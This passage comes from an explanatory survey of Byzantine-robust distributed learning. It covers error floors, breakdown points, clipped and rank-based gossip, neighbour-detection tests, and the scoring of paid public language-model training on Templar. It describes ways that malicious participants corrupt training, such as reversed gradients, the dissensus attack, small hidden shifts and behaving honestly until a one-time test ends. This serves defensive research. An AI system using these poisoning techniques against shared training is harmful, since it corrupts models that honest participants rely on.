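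Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing as a remedy. In each round the server shuffles the messages, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the group averages. Averaging makes the rule's inputs more alike, cutting the expected squared distance between two of them by a factor of s.

The drawback is that one Byzantine message can corrupt the average of its whole group. With four Byzantine participants among 20, a median can still handle groups of two, where up to four of the ten averages are bad, but not groups of three, where up to four of the seven are. The theorem for Krum requires fewer than a quarter of the group averages to be bad, so it does not cover even groups of two when a fifth of participants are Byzantine.

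Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training with bucketing and local momentum reduces the average squared gradient to order (b/N)G². They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so only the constant could improve.

### Mixing instead of shuffling

The guarantee for bucketing holds on average over random shuffles. An unlucky shuffle may put similar messages in the same bucket, so that the bucket averages disagree as much as the original messages did, and a run of thousands of rounds will include some of these shuffles. Allouah and colleagues therefore replaced the shuffle with nearest-neighbour mixing, which is deterministic. It lowers κ because it shrinks the spread of the honest messages by a factor of order b/N and moves their average only a little.

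The theorem covers smooth losses, convex or not, when participants compute full gradients. After T rounds, the server returns the model at which its combined gradient was shortest. The squared length of the true gradient at that model is at most 4κG² plus a term that falls like 1/T.

In the example with 20 participants, training still ends at x = 0 with mixing. At that point the sixteen zeros stay at zero and the four messages of −5 become −1.25, so the median is still zero. No aggregation step can remove an error that arises because identical messages have two possible explanations.

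### Differences that grow with the gradient

A fixed limit G on disagreement rules out very simple problems. Suppose one participant's data give the loss ½x² and another's give a constant loss. Their gradients are x and 0, so the gap grows without limit as x grows. The same thing happens in ordinary least-squares regression.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed a weaker condition, which researchers on honest distributed training already used. With F now standing for the average loss of the honest participants, it requires

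(1/(N−b)) · Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇F(x)‖²

for every x, where the sum runs over the honest participants. G measures the disagreement that remains at the common minimiser, where ∇F is zero. B measures disagreement that grows in proportion to the average gradient. The gradients x and 0 have an average of x/2 and a spread of x²/4, so G = 0 and B = 1 are enough.

B lowers the breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can give any guarantee unless

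b/N < 1/(2 + B²).

The limit 1/(2 + B²) equals the usual one half when B = 0. An example at the breakdown point shows why it is lower when B is larger. Suppose 12 of 20 participants have completely flat losses, so they always send zero. Four others have the loss ½x², and the last four have ½(x − z)². One of these two groups of four is Byzantine. The zeros don't favor either minimizer, 0 or z, and the two groups are the same size, so the server can't tell which is honest. Whichever it is, G = 0 and B² = 3, so the limit is exactly 4/20, the Byzantine fraction. Since z can be arbitrarily large, so can the error.

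Below the breakdown point, the limit on what any method can guarantee for μ-strongly convex losses becomes

b · G² / (8μ(N − (2 + B²)b)).

For convex losses, B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 always suffices, where L_max is the largest curvature of any honest participant's loss and μ is the constant of their average loss. If L_max/μ is 10, then B² = 19, and the guarantee fails once 1 in 21 participants is Byzantine. But the formula is pessimistic. For the gradients x and 0, it gives B² = 3, when B² = 1 is enough.

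Allouah and colleagues tested the breakdown point on MNIST with logistic regression. Ten honest participants each held images of one digit, and between one and nine Byzantine participants sent reversed gradients. The server applied mixing followed by the trimmed mean, Krum or one of the two medians. All four combinations failed when more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine, that is, once there were at least four attackers. A breakdown point of a quarter corresponds to B² = 2. The experiment is limited evidence for the formula, because the exact B of this task is unknown and the paper only estimates G and B with a heuristic.

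In a second test, a least-squares regression with 20 honest participants, the curvatures could be calculated exactly. The upper bound was close to the measured error when few participants were Byzantine. When more than a quarter were Byzantine, the bound was of no use because it exceeded the loss at the start of training.

### How many gradients it takes

Shi and colleagues separated the error floor from the time needed to reach it. They assume B = 0. For strongly convex losses they prove that the gradient norm can stay as high as order √κ · G, and that coming within ε of the floor can take each honest participant on the order of

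κσ²/ε² + σ²/((N − b)ε²) + √(L/μ) · log(1/ε)

gradients. The second term is the usual benefit of collaboration, and it shrinks as honest participants join. The first does not, because κ multiplies the average spread of the honest messages, and more participants don't reduce that.

For N = 20, b = 4 and the best possible κ, which is b/(N−2b) = 1/3, the first two terms add up to 0.40σ²/ε². A participant training alone needs σ²/ε², about 2.5 times as much. With 2,000 participants, 400 of them Byzantine, the ratio is only 3. This is a worst case over all rules with the same κ. Alistarh and colleagues' lower bound, which is for identical data and the best rule a server could choose, has (b/N)² = 0.04 in place of κ.

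Shi and colleagues also give a matching method that uses Nesterov's acceleration, a form of momentum in which participants compute gradients at a point slightly ahead of the current model. Training runs in stages, and the batch size doubles with each stage to reduce noise. If L/μ = 100, each stage after the first lasts 42 rounds.

The accelerated method is described as optimal, and its bounds match the lower bounds in their dependence on ε, σ, κ and N, but not on L/μ. The proved floor on the gradient norm is about 11√(L/μ) times √κ · G, and the noise terms are larger than in the lower bounds by a factor of (L/μ)^(3/2). At L/μ = 100, these factors are about 113 and 1,000. Without acceleration, robust gradient descent has an average squared gradient norm of at most κG² over a long run, with no L/μ factor, but it needs on the order of L/μ rounds instead of √(L/μ). On a parabola, a constant error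 makes both methods settle at the same point, so part of the larger floor may come from the proof rather than the method.

### The floor for noisy gradients and general differences

Ruan and colleagues combined the pieces: noisy gradients, the condition with both G and B, any (b, κ)-robust rule, and training with or without local momentum. Training comes to rest where the error e of the combined gradient is as long as the true gradient, and without noise a (b, κ)-robust rule keeps ‖e‖² below κ(G² + B²‖∇F‖²). Together these give

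‖∇F‖² ≤ κG² / (1 − κB²).

This works only if κB² is below 1. Otherwise the error can be as long as the gradient itself, and training can stop anywhere.

Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which every strongly convex loss satisfies, the excess loss is at most ‖∇F‖²/(2μ), so its floor is κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)). For N = 20 and b = 4, the smallest possible κ is 1/3, which makes the floor on the squared gradient G²/(3 − B²). The last column shows how many times more rounds full-gradient training needs, according to the bound of Allouah and colleagues.

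| B² | Floor on the squared gradient | Floor on the excess loss | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 G² | 0.17 G²/μ | × 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 G² | 0.25 G²/μ | × 1.5 |
| 2 | G² | 0.5 G²/μ | × 3 |
| 2.5 | 2 G² | G²/μ | × 6 |
| 2.9 | 10 G² | 5 G²/μ | × 30 |
| 3 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The guarantee vanishes at B = √3, or about 1.73, where the breakdown point reaches 4/20. For rules used in practice, it ends at a smaller B. The best proved κ for the trimmed mean is 2.67 at these numbers, so its guarantee ends at B = 0.61. For the two medians, κ is 7.1 and the guarantee ends at B = 0.38.

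However, G and B are not unique. If the model stays in a bounded region, a designer can describe the same data with a smaller B and a larger G, as Karimireddy and colleagues note. This restores the guarantee but raises the error floor.

If G = 0, all honest participants share a minimiser and the heterogeneity floor is zero, however much their gradients differ elsewhere. Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved convergence to the optimum in this case for small enough B. They argue that the case is realistic for large neural networks, which can fit everyone's data at once. Honest gradients then become more similar as training proceeds, which makes attacks harder to disguise.

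### With and without momentum

When data differ, the floors from the previous section gain terms in G and B. The following bounds leave out constants.

| Method | Smooth loss, squared gradient | Polyak-Łojasiewicz loss, excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 1/√T, down to κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²) | 1/T, down to κ(G² + σ²)/(μ(1 − κB²)) |
| Local momentum | 1/√T, down to κG²/(1 − κB²) | 1/T, down to κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)) |

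Momentum again removes σ² from the floor, but not G², and does not change the speed of convergence. In both rows, B also slows convergence to the floor, by a factor of 1/(1 − κB²) for smooth losses and by up to the square of that factor under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition.

For B = 0, the proved floor is 56κG² with momentum and close to κ(G² + σ²) without momentum when the steps are small, so the theorems show a benefit from momentum only if σ² is more than about 55 times G². The condition on B is also stricter with momentum. Without it, the proof allows κB² to come arbitrarily close to 1 if the steps are short enough, while the proof with momentum requires κB² < 1/56. For κ = 1/3, these limits are B < 1.73 and B < 0.23. Ruan and colleagues mention that other parameter choices relax the limit with momentum to κB² < 1/28, or B < 0.33. Nothing suggests that momentum fails at such small values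 of B, but the theory does not cover momentum for values between these limits and 1.73.

### Why better analysis cannot lower the floor

Ruan and colleagues prove that the floor is of the right order for every κ with κB² < 1. Their example has two honest participants, no Byzantine ones, and the losses

f₁(x) = ½(μ + c)x² + dx and f₂(x) = ½(μ − c)x² − dx.

The average is ½μx², with its minimiser at 0. The two gradients lie cx + d above and below the average gradient μx. A (b, κ)-robust rule may miss the average by √κ times this distance, so let the rule return

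μx − √κ · (cx + d)

in every round. This is the exact gradient of another parabola, whose minimiser is √κ · d/(μ − √κ · c), and training converges there.

When κ = 1/3 and μ = G = B = 1, the upper bound on the squared gradient is 0.5. The paper's values, c = 0.87 and d = 0.5, give a squared gradient of 0.33, but c = 0.58 and d = 0.82 also satisfy the condition and give exactly 0.5. The floor is therefore exact, including its constant, when only κ is known about the rule. A similar example, in which each participant's noise is +σ or −σ with equal probability, shows that the noise part of the floor is also unavoidable without momentum.

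This proof assumes that the aggregation rule errs in the most harmful direction every time, so an actual median may do better than its κ suggests. The lower limit of Allouah and colleagues holds for any method, but for the best possible κ it is a quarter of the floor in the table, just as 0.195 is a quarter of 0.78 in the opening example.

A robust rule can also introduce error when nobody attacks. Ruan and colleagues cite a recent result that a rule built to withstand b Byzantine participants must have a κ of at least b/(N−b), even if all N are honest. For N = 20 and b = 4, this minimum is 1/4. The opening example shows the effect. When everyone is honest, the spread of the gradients is 4 and the rule's output differs from their average by 1.

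### What the experiments of 2026 test

Ruan and colleagues first simulated a one-parameter problem with 20 honest participants. Seven had the loss ½x² + cx, seven had ½x² − cx and six had a steeper parabola, with constants chosen so that the condition on G and B held with equality. The aggregation rule's output differed from the average by the maximum that κ allows, always in the harmful direction. For κ of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the final error grew with B², and faster for larger κ. For κ = 0.2 and G = 1, the formula predicts a squared gradient of 0.2 at B = 0 and 0.33 at B² = 2.

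This simulation cannot show the guarantee vanishing, because the construction works only for B² below 14/6 and κB² therefore never exceeds 0.47. Its values can still be far above 1/56, the most that the proof for momentum allows.

The other tests used neural networks, whose losses are not convex. On MNIST, 17 participants trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 units, using batches of 1 or 64 images. The researchers controlled how much the participants' data differed. As a benchmark, they averaged only the honest participants' messages, which a real server could not do.

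When participants had very different data, batches of 64 and no attackers among them, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules stayed noticeably behind the benchmark. This is consistent with an error floor that depends on G² and not σ². With very different data and batches of one image, momentum helped under every rule, both without attackers and with four Byzantine participants that flipped labels, reversed gradients or used the small steady shifts of Baruch and colleagues, but a gap to the benchmark remained throughout. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 50,000 rounds showed the same pattern. The paper presents these results as curves and does not estimate G, B or κ for the networks, so they confirm the direction of the theory's predictions but not the size of the floor.

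### Whether joining pays

Participants can compare the floor with what they would achieve on their own. Suppose their losses are parabolas of equal curvature μ, so that B = 0, and each has enough data to find its own minimiser exactly. If they care about the common loss F, training alone leaves them with an average excess loss of G²/(2μ). Robust training guarantees an excess loss of at most κG²/(2μ), so joining is guaranteed to help the average participant only if κ < 1. With the best possible κ, that means b < N/3. Among 20 participants, the guarantee therefore allows up to six Byzantine ones, or up to two with the κ proved for the trimmed mean.

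A participant whose data are close to the average has less to gain from joint training. At κ = 1/3, a participant gets a better guarantee by training alone if the distance between its own minimiser and the common one is less than 58% of the typical distance.

Participants who care only about their own data and have plenty of it should train alone even if everyone else is honest. With little data the choice is less obvious. Let τ² be the mean squared error of a minimiser that a participant estimates alone, and D² the mean squared distance between participants' true minimisers and their average. In a large honest group the error is about D², so joining pays if D² < τ². Byzantine participants can add up to κ(D² + τ²), because both kinds of disagreement give them room. Joining is then guaranteed to pay only if

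D² < τ² · (1 − κ)/(1 + κ),

which is τ²/2 at κ = 1/3. Byzantine participants thus halve the difference in data that makes joining worthwhile.

Most of this harm falls on participants with unusual data. Suppose that, among the 20 participants in the earlier example, the four whose minimiser is 5 are honest and four of the others lie. Averaging the honest gradients would bring the model to 1.25, where each of the four has a loss of 7.0 on its own data. Robust training brings the model to 0, where their loss is 12.5, while training alone would bring their loss to zero. The other twelve honest participants gain nothing from the four taking part, since they could have reached 0 by themselves. If the four leave, the remaining honest participants all have the same data, so G falls to zero and the floor disappears, but the model stays the same.

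## Byzantine neighbours in a network without a server

With a server, all honest participants end up with the same model, even if it is a bad one. In the gossip setting, participants see only their neighbours' models, and a Byzantine participant can send different models to different neighbours. The honest participants' models can therefore drift apart as well as become less accurate. The payments between strategic neighbours were designed on the assumption that nobody would send different neighbours different models.

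The number of Byzantine participants also matters less than their position in the network. One linked to everybody can disturb the whole network, while fifty behind a single link can do little. But plain gossip gives no protection against even one link to a Byzantine participant. On the ring of five from the first section, a participant with the value 3 gives weight 0.4 to its own value and 0.3 to each neighbour's. If its honest neighbour sends 5 and its Byzantine neighbour sends 100, its new value is 32.7, which it passes on in the next round.

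### Agreement on the wrong mix

Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, studied the case of one parameter, convex losses and a link between every pair of participants. They proved that no algorithm can always minimise the average of the honest losses if even one participant may be Byzantine. They therefore set the weaker goal that the honest participants agree on a minimiser of some weighted average of their losses, with as few zero weights as possible. If up to b participants may be Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee positive weights for more than h − b of the h honest participants.

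Their first algorithm reaches that number. Every participant broadcasts its whole loss function through a protocol that ensures all honest participants receive the same version. For a candidate x, each participant ignores the b largest positive slopes and the b most negative ones, and chooses an x where the remaining slopes sum to zero. For parabolas of equal curvature, this gives the trimmed mean of the minimisers. If the honest minimisers are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 and two Byzantine participants claim 100, the participants at 1 and 2 have no influence.

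The algorithm needs fewer than a third of the participants to be Byzantine (N > 3b), whereas the limit with a server is one half. If each participant holds 0 or 1 and uses the loss (x − own value)², agreeing on a minimiser also solves Byzantine agreement, which is impossible when a third of the participants are Byzantine. Su and Vaidya also gave an algorithm for losses that are mixes of a few common functions, provided the minimisers of those functions overlap enough.

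Broadcasting loss functions is impractical for large models, and most networks don't link every pair of participants. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) replaced the broadcast with local trimming. Let b_loc be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest participant has. In each round a participant discards up to b_loc received values above its own, starting with the highest, and up to b_loc below its own, starting with the lowest. It averages the rest with its own value and takes a gradient step.

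In a network of five participants, all linked to each other, four are honest and have minimisers at 1, 2, 3 and 5, so the right answer is 2.75. The fifth is Byzantine, b_loc is 1, and each participant gives equal weight to the values it keeps. As the step size shrinks, the honest copies come close together, but each stays slightly nearer its own minimiser, so their order does not change.

- If the Byzantine participant always sends a huge value, every honest participant discards it. The participants at 2, 3 and 5 also discard the lowest value, which comes from the participant at 1. They listen only to each other, the participant at 1 follows them, and all four settle at (2 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3.33.
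- If it always sends a very low value, the participant at 5 loses its influence instead, and all four settle at 2.
- If it sends a low value to the participants at 1 and 2 and a high value to those at 3 and 5, the weights become 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, and all four settle at 2.67. The lie does not keep them apart, because each exchange shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest copy to a third.

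The Byzantine participant can also switch between its lies from time to time, which keeps the honest participants' copies moving back and forth between 2 and 3.33 for as long as training lasts.

Trimming changes the weights because it is one-sided. The participant at 3 ignores the one at 1, but the one at 1 still listens to the one at 3. Each participant's averaging weights still add up to one, but the weights that the others give to a particular participant no longer do. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that with fixed weights of this kind, gossip training converges to a minimiser of Σ qᵢfᵢ, where qᵢ is the influence of participant i's value on the final agreement. This is the minimiser of the average loss only when all the qᵢ are equal.

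If the network is dense enough, the honest copies end up between the smallest and the largest honest minimiser, here between 1 and 5, whatever the Byzantine participants send. Dense enough means that for any two separate groups of participants, at least one group contains a member with 2b_loc + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. For b_loc = 1, five participants with all possible links just meet this condition. A ring does not, because each participant has only two neighbours, and a participant whose value lies between theirs discards both and has no neighbour left to average with.

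A bound on the number of Byzantine neighbours each honest participant has can also allow most of the network to be Byzantine. In a ring of 100 participants, 98 can be Byzantine while the two honest ones, who sit side by side, have only one Byzantine neighbour each. Sundaram and Gharesifard show that large Byzantine sets satisfying such a bound limit the accuracy of any algorithm, and that finding the size of the largest such set is NP-hard.

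*Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries* (2024) extends these single-parameter results to convex losses with several parameters and characterises a region that all honest copies reach. One of its algorithms, which filters neighbours only by distance, works on much sparser networks but does not guarantee that honest participants agree.

### Clipping the differences

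He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) objected in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* that trimming needs dense networks, that its proofs give no convergence rate, and that nobody had shown it to be better than training alone. In each round of their method, participant i does the following:

1. It updates a running average of its own gradients, the local momentum described earlier.
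2. It moves its model against that average and sends the result to its neighbours.
3. For each neighbour j it computes the difference xⱼ − xᵢ and shortens it to length τᵢ if it is longer.
4. It adds the weighted sum of these differences to its own model.

The last two steps are

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ).

With τ = 4, the participant on the ring that received 5 and 100 moves to 3 + 0.3 · 2 + 0.3 · 4 = 4.8 instead of 32.7.

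Clipping can also preserve the honest average. If two honest neighbours use the same clipping threshold τ, each moves towards the other by the same amount, even when clipping shortens the difference between them, so their mean does not change. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a common τ. Only the Byzantine messages then shift the honest average.

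The spectral gap 1−ρ determines whether clipping is enough. He and colleagues compute it for the honest participants alone, after returning to each one the weight it gave to Byzantine neighbours. Let δ be the largest such weight. One exchange with a suitable τ multiplies the root-mean-square distance of the honest copies from their old average by at most

1 − (1−ρ) + c√δ,

where c is a constant. Honest averaging supplies the gain of 1−ρ, and Byzantine neighbours can take back c√δ of it. The guarantee therefore needs δ to be smaller than (1−ρ)²/c². On a ring of 100 with one Byzantine participant, the other 99 form a line with a gap of about 0.0003. Even with c = 1, δ would have to be below about a ten-millionth, and a Byzantine neighbour on this ring has a weight of 0.3.

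No method could remove the dependence on the network, as an example from the paper shows. Two groups of 100 honest participants are each fully connected, and a single link joins the groups. One Byzantine participant has a link to each group, so it controls two of the 9,903 links. Everyone in group A holds 0. In one case, group B also holds 0, and the Byzantine participant pretends to link A to a third group that holds 1. In the other, group B holds 1 and the pretended group holds 0. Group A cannot tell the cases apart, because in both of them one outside link leads to zeros and the other to ones, so it must give the same answer. The true average over honest participants is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so A's answer is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

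He and colleagues also designed an attack for networks, called dissensus. The Byzantine neighbour calculates how far a participant's honest neighbours will move its value and sends a message that cancels the change. If a participant holds 3 and its honest neighbour holds 5, the Byzantine neighbour sends 1, and with equal weights the participant stays at 3. Clipping does not help here, because the false message is as far from the participant's value as the honest one.

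For smooth losses, convex or not, the average squared gradient at the mean of the honest models falls like 1/√T to a floor of order

δG²/(1−ρ)²,

where G again measures how much honest participants' data differ. Disagreement among the honest copies vanishes like 1/T, so in the long run they share one model with a bias. If everybody has a link to everybody else, the gap is 1 and the floor has the same order as with a server. He and colleagues suggest that a gap of 0.35 and a Byzantine weight of 10% are safe, but by the formula above this requires c to be below about 1.1, and later authors describe the constant in this condition as large.

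The theory also needs a τ that depends on which neighbours are honest. If τ is too small, it clips honest neighbours' differences too much, and if it is too large, it lets Byzantine ones through. The value that best balances these two errors is computed from the honest neighbours only. In their experiments, He and colleagues instead set τ from the distances to the closest neighbours, a choice their theorems do not cover.

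In one experiment without attackers, two tightly linked groups joined by a single link trained on MNIST, one holding the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. Under the trimmed mean and the geometric median, accuracy stopped at 50% because each group treated the one message from the other side as an outlier. Clipped gossip did as well as plain gossip. Adding a second link at random raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286 and sped up both forms of gossip, but accuracy under the median and the trimmed mean stayed at 50%.

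Honest nodes can end up with different models even when their data are alike. On CIFAR-10, with the images divided at random between the two groups, each group's models were over 80% accurate under the median or the trimmed mean. The average of all the models was less than 30% accurate, because the groups had reached different minima of a non-convex loss. With a strongly convex loss, two groups with the same data could not have separated this way.

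### How many Byzantine neighbours a network can bear

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) analysed the breakdown point of a network in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*. They measure connectedness by the algebraic connectivity λ₂ of the honest participants' network. When all links have equal weight, λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with each participant's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, which corresponds to full agreement. λ₂ is larger when more links join any two parts of the network.

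They call a method robust if, after the exchange, the honest copies are on average strictly closer to the original honest mean than before. They prove that no method can guarantee this on all networks with a given λ₂ and b_loc unless

2 · b_loc < λ₂.

The proof uses three groups of m participants. Each participant is linked to everyone in its own group and to k members of each other group, and any one group may be Byzantine. Suppose group A holds 0 and receives 1 from B and 0 from C. If B is Byzantine, all honest participants already agree, and a robust method must leave them where they are. Group A cannot rule this out, so it stays at 0. Now suppose A and B are both honest, with A holding 0 and B holding 1, and C sends 0 to A and 1 to B. Group A receives the same messages as before and stays at 0. By the same reasoning B stays at 1, so neither group moves closer to their average of 0.5.

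In this network b_loc = k and λ₂ = 2k, exactly at the limit, whatever the group size m. With m = 100 and k = 8, each honest participant has 107 honest neighbours and only 8 Byzantine ones, yet no method is robust. With a server, the honest participants could easily outvote a 7% Byzantine minority.

The paper's practical rule, CS₊, clips differences as clipped gossip does but sets the threshold by rank. Each participant sorts the differences by length and shortens any that are longer than the 2b_loc-th longest to that length. For example, suppose b_loc = 1 and a participant with value 3 receives 4, 5, 1 and 6 from honest neighbours and 100 from a Byzantine one. The differences are 1, 2, −2, 3 and 97. The second longest is 3, so 97 is clipped to 3, and the sum is 7 instead of the honest 4. At least b_loc of the 2b_loc longest differences come from honest neighbours, so a Byzantine neighbour's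 clipped difference is never longer than the longest honest one.

This rule is robust when 4 · b_loc < λ₂, a factor of two short of the limit. A participant that knew which neighbours were honest could choose a threshold that reaches the limit, but whether a practical rule can do so is an open question. The same analysis gives 8 · b_loc < λ₂ for the threshold in the theory of He and colleagues and for discarding the b_loc longest differences.

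If all participants are linked to each other, λ₂ is the number of honest participants and b_loc the number of Byzantine ones. The limit on the Byzantine share is then one third, as for Su and Vaidya, and the clipping rule tolerates just under one fifth. Among 100 participants, that is 33 and 19 Byzantine ones. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the condition for IOS, a 2023 method that removes outliers one by one, is 8 · b_loc · √(number of honest participants) ≤ λ₂, which allows only one Byzantine participant among the 100.

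Sparser networks tolerate fewer. The table gives the largest b_loc that satisfies each condition.

| Network of honest participants | λ₂ | Limit for any method | CS₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, all possible links | 80 | 39 | 19 |
| 26, all possible links | 26 | 12 | 6 |
| Two groups of 13, each participant with 8 links to the other group | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Random network, 16 honest neighbours each, any large size | about 8.3 | 4 | 2 |
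| Line of 99 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The random network is encouraging for large systems because its λ₂ stays near 8.3 however many participants join, as long as the links are spread at random. A line or a ring cannot tolerate even one Byzantine neighbour.

A network that violates the limit may still tolerate Byzantine neighbours. The theorem rules out any better guarantee that uses only λ₂ and b_loc, but a more detailed description of a particular network might allow one.

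Repeated exchanges bring the honest copies closer together, but each exchange can also move their average. In the network with two groups of 13 and b_loc = 1, the bound on the squared movement of the average over many exchanges is about twice the initial spread of the copies. The honest participants might therefore agree on a model that is further from their initial average than their own models were at the start.

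For training, Gaucher and colleagues combine the clipping rule with local momentum. They prove that the average squared gradient of a smooth loss falls like 1/√T to a floor. Write u for 4b_loc/λ₂ and g for λ₂ divided by the largest eigenvalue. With several exchanges per gradient, the floor is of order

u · G² / (g(1−u)²).

Because u already contains 1/λ₂, this grows as connectivity worsens, at the same rate as the floor of clipped gossip, which needs only one exchange. The improvement is that the guarantee tolerates more Byzantine neighbours and participants can compute the threshold.

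They also designed a stronger attack, in which Byzantine participants push the honest participants' models apart along the pattern of disagreement that the network averages out most slowly. In the two-group network, this is disagreement between the groups. On MNIST, after 300 rounds, this attack did more damage than dissensus to clipped gossip, IOS and the discarding rule, and the new clipping rule held up best. Each result comes from a single random seed, so small differences between the rules mean little.

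### Finding the Byzantine neighbours and cutting them off

If a participant knew which of its neighbours were Byzantine, it could ignore them, and the error floor would disappear. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to identify these neighbours with a statistical test in a three-phase method called DRSGD-ByMI.

In the warm-up phase, participants train with any existing robust gossip method until their models nearly agree. In the detection phase, each participant j splits some unused data into two halves, computes a gradient on each half and sends both to its neighbours. Participant i forms a robust estimate ĝᵢ of the average gradient from the first halves and gives each neighbour a score. In its simplest form the score is the inner product

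Sᵢⱼ = (gⱼ¹ − ĝᵢ) · (gⱼ² − ĝᵢ),

where gⱼ¹ and gⱼ² are the gradients from the two halves.

If j is honest, both brackets contain only sampling noise, which is independent between the two halves, so the score is symmetric around zero. If j's true gradient differs from the honest one by a vector v, both brackets also contain v, and the score is around ‖v‖².

This symmetry replaces a table of critical values. The number of neighbours that score −r or lower is an estimate of how many honest ones score r or higher by chance. Participant i takes the smallest threshold r at which

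(number with score ≤ −r) / (number with score ≥ r) ≤ α

and cuts off everyone at or above it. If one neighbour scores −3 or lower and six score 3 or higher, about one of those six is probably honest. The estimated share of mistakes is 1/6, which is acceptable at α = 0.2.

In the optimisation phase, participants train by ordinary gossip with the neighbours they have not cut. Cutting is one-sided, like trimming, so without a correction training would again lead to the minimiser of a weighted mix of the participants' losses. The method therefore estimates each participant's influence qᵢ on the final agreement and divides its gradient by qᵢ, so a participant with half the normal influence takes steps twice as long.

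If every honest participant has cut off all its Byzantine neighbours and the remaining honest network is still connected, the average squared gradient falls towards zero at the rate 1/√((N−b)T), which honest participants would achieve on their own for smooth non-convex losses. Zhang and colleagues prove that both conditions hold with high probability on large random networks, under the following assumptions.

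Honest participants must draw their data from the same distribution. The lower bounds of the previous section are proportional to G², so they do not rule out exact convergence when G is close to zero. If the data differed, an honest participant with unusual data would have a different v from the others, get a high score in the test and lose its links.

Each Byzantine participant's gradient must also differ from the honest one by more than the sampling error. This assumption excludes the small shifts behind Yin and colleagues' lower bound for identical data. As Zhang and colleagues gradually weakened the attack in a simulated regression, the test missed more attackers and the final error rose.

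The test runs only once, so a participant that computes honest gradients until the detection phase ends keeps all its links, and the others then average its messages without protection. The paper's model also excludes this case, because it defines a Byzantine participant as one whose data come from a different, fixed distribution.

The guarantee also holds only for very large networks. The bound allows each participant in a network of N to cut off up to 2(ln N)³ honest neighbours by mistake. For the 150 participants in the experiments, this is about 250, more than the whole network. If half of all pairs are linked, the theorem guaranteeing that the honest network stays connected begins to apply at about 5,000 participants.

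The experimental results were much better than the theorem guarantees. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), with 30 of 150 participants Byzantine, the test found practically all of them under three kinds of attack. Between 4% and 40% of the neighbours that participants cut off were honest, and in five of 18 cases this share was above the 20% target. The networks had so many links that losing these honest neighbours did not matter.

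Final accuracy on MNIST was about 97% throughout, but the gain from detection depended on the robust method used for comparison. When attackers reversed their gradients, IOS alone reached 10.9%, while BALANCE, which filters neighbours by distance, reached 97.2% without detection. All the attacks were strong and began before the test, which are the conditions in which the test works best.

In the method of Dezhboro and colleagues, each participant instead scores its neighbours in every round and randomly drops links to suspicious ones. Both ends of a link drop it together and add its weight to their own, so the average over honest participants is preserved. Participants also exchange running estimates of the average gradient (gradient tracking) and clip these as well as the models. For strongly convex losses, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round to a floor that depends on gradient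 noise but not on G², provided that every link to a Byzantine participant is always dropped. The paper's scoring rule does not meet this condition, because it keeps each link with at least a small fixed probability. When Byzantine messages get through, their effects accumulate in the gradient estimates. A modified version gradually reduces the influence of past values on the estimates, but its floor also depends on the clipping radius.

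### Rates for convex and strongly convex losses

| Method | Loss | Guarantee for honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Local trimming (Sundaram and Gharesifard) | Convex, one parameter | Agreement between the honest minimisers, no rate |
| Clipped gossip (He and colleagues) | Smooth, non-convex | 1/√T, down to a floor |
| Clipping by rank (Gaucher and colleagues) | Smooth, non-convex | 1/√T, down to a floor |
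| Tracking with dropped links (Dezhboro and colleagues) | Strongly convex | Constant factor per round, down to a floor |
| DRSGD-ByMI (Zhang and colleagues) | Smooth, non-convex, identical data | 1/√T, no floor |

Zhang and colleagues list a few other methods, including BALANCE, with proofs for strongly convex losses, but these proofs guarantee only that the error falls to a nonzero level. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the results above guarantee where the honest copies converge, but not how fast.

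As with a server, the theorems for non-convex losses also bound the excess loss when the loss is convex. Up to constant factors, the floor of clipped gossip becomes δG²/(μ(1−ρ)²) for a μ-strongly convex loss, and R√δ · G/(1−ρ) for a convex loss if the model stays within distance R of the minimiser.

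## Public training runs that pay strangers for updates

In the experiments so far, researchers decided how many participants there were and which of them cheated. Some public training runs now let anyone with suitable hardware join, and pay them for their gradients. The organisers do not know who the participants are, how many want to cheat or whether several accounts belong to one person.

Templar is a useful case because its developers published the scoring rules and participants have attacked them to earn real money. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors to AI projects in its own currency, TAO. Bittensor calls each project a subnet, and Templar was Subnet 3. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Templar's scoring system, Gauntlet, and a first run that trained a language model with 1.2 billion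 parameters.

### Scoring an update by the loss it removes

In each round a participant receives its own portion of text, computes a compressed gradient and uploads it to cloud storage that everyone can read. A validator, which does the work of the server, then tests some of the uploads. It measures the current model's loss on randomly chosen text, applies a single participant's message m with a small step β, and measures the loss again:

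score = loss(x) − loss(x − β · sign(m)).

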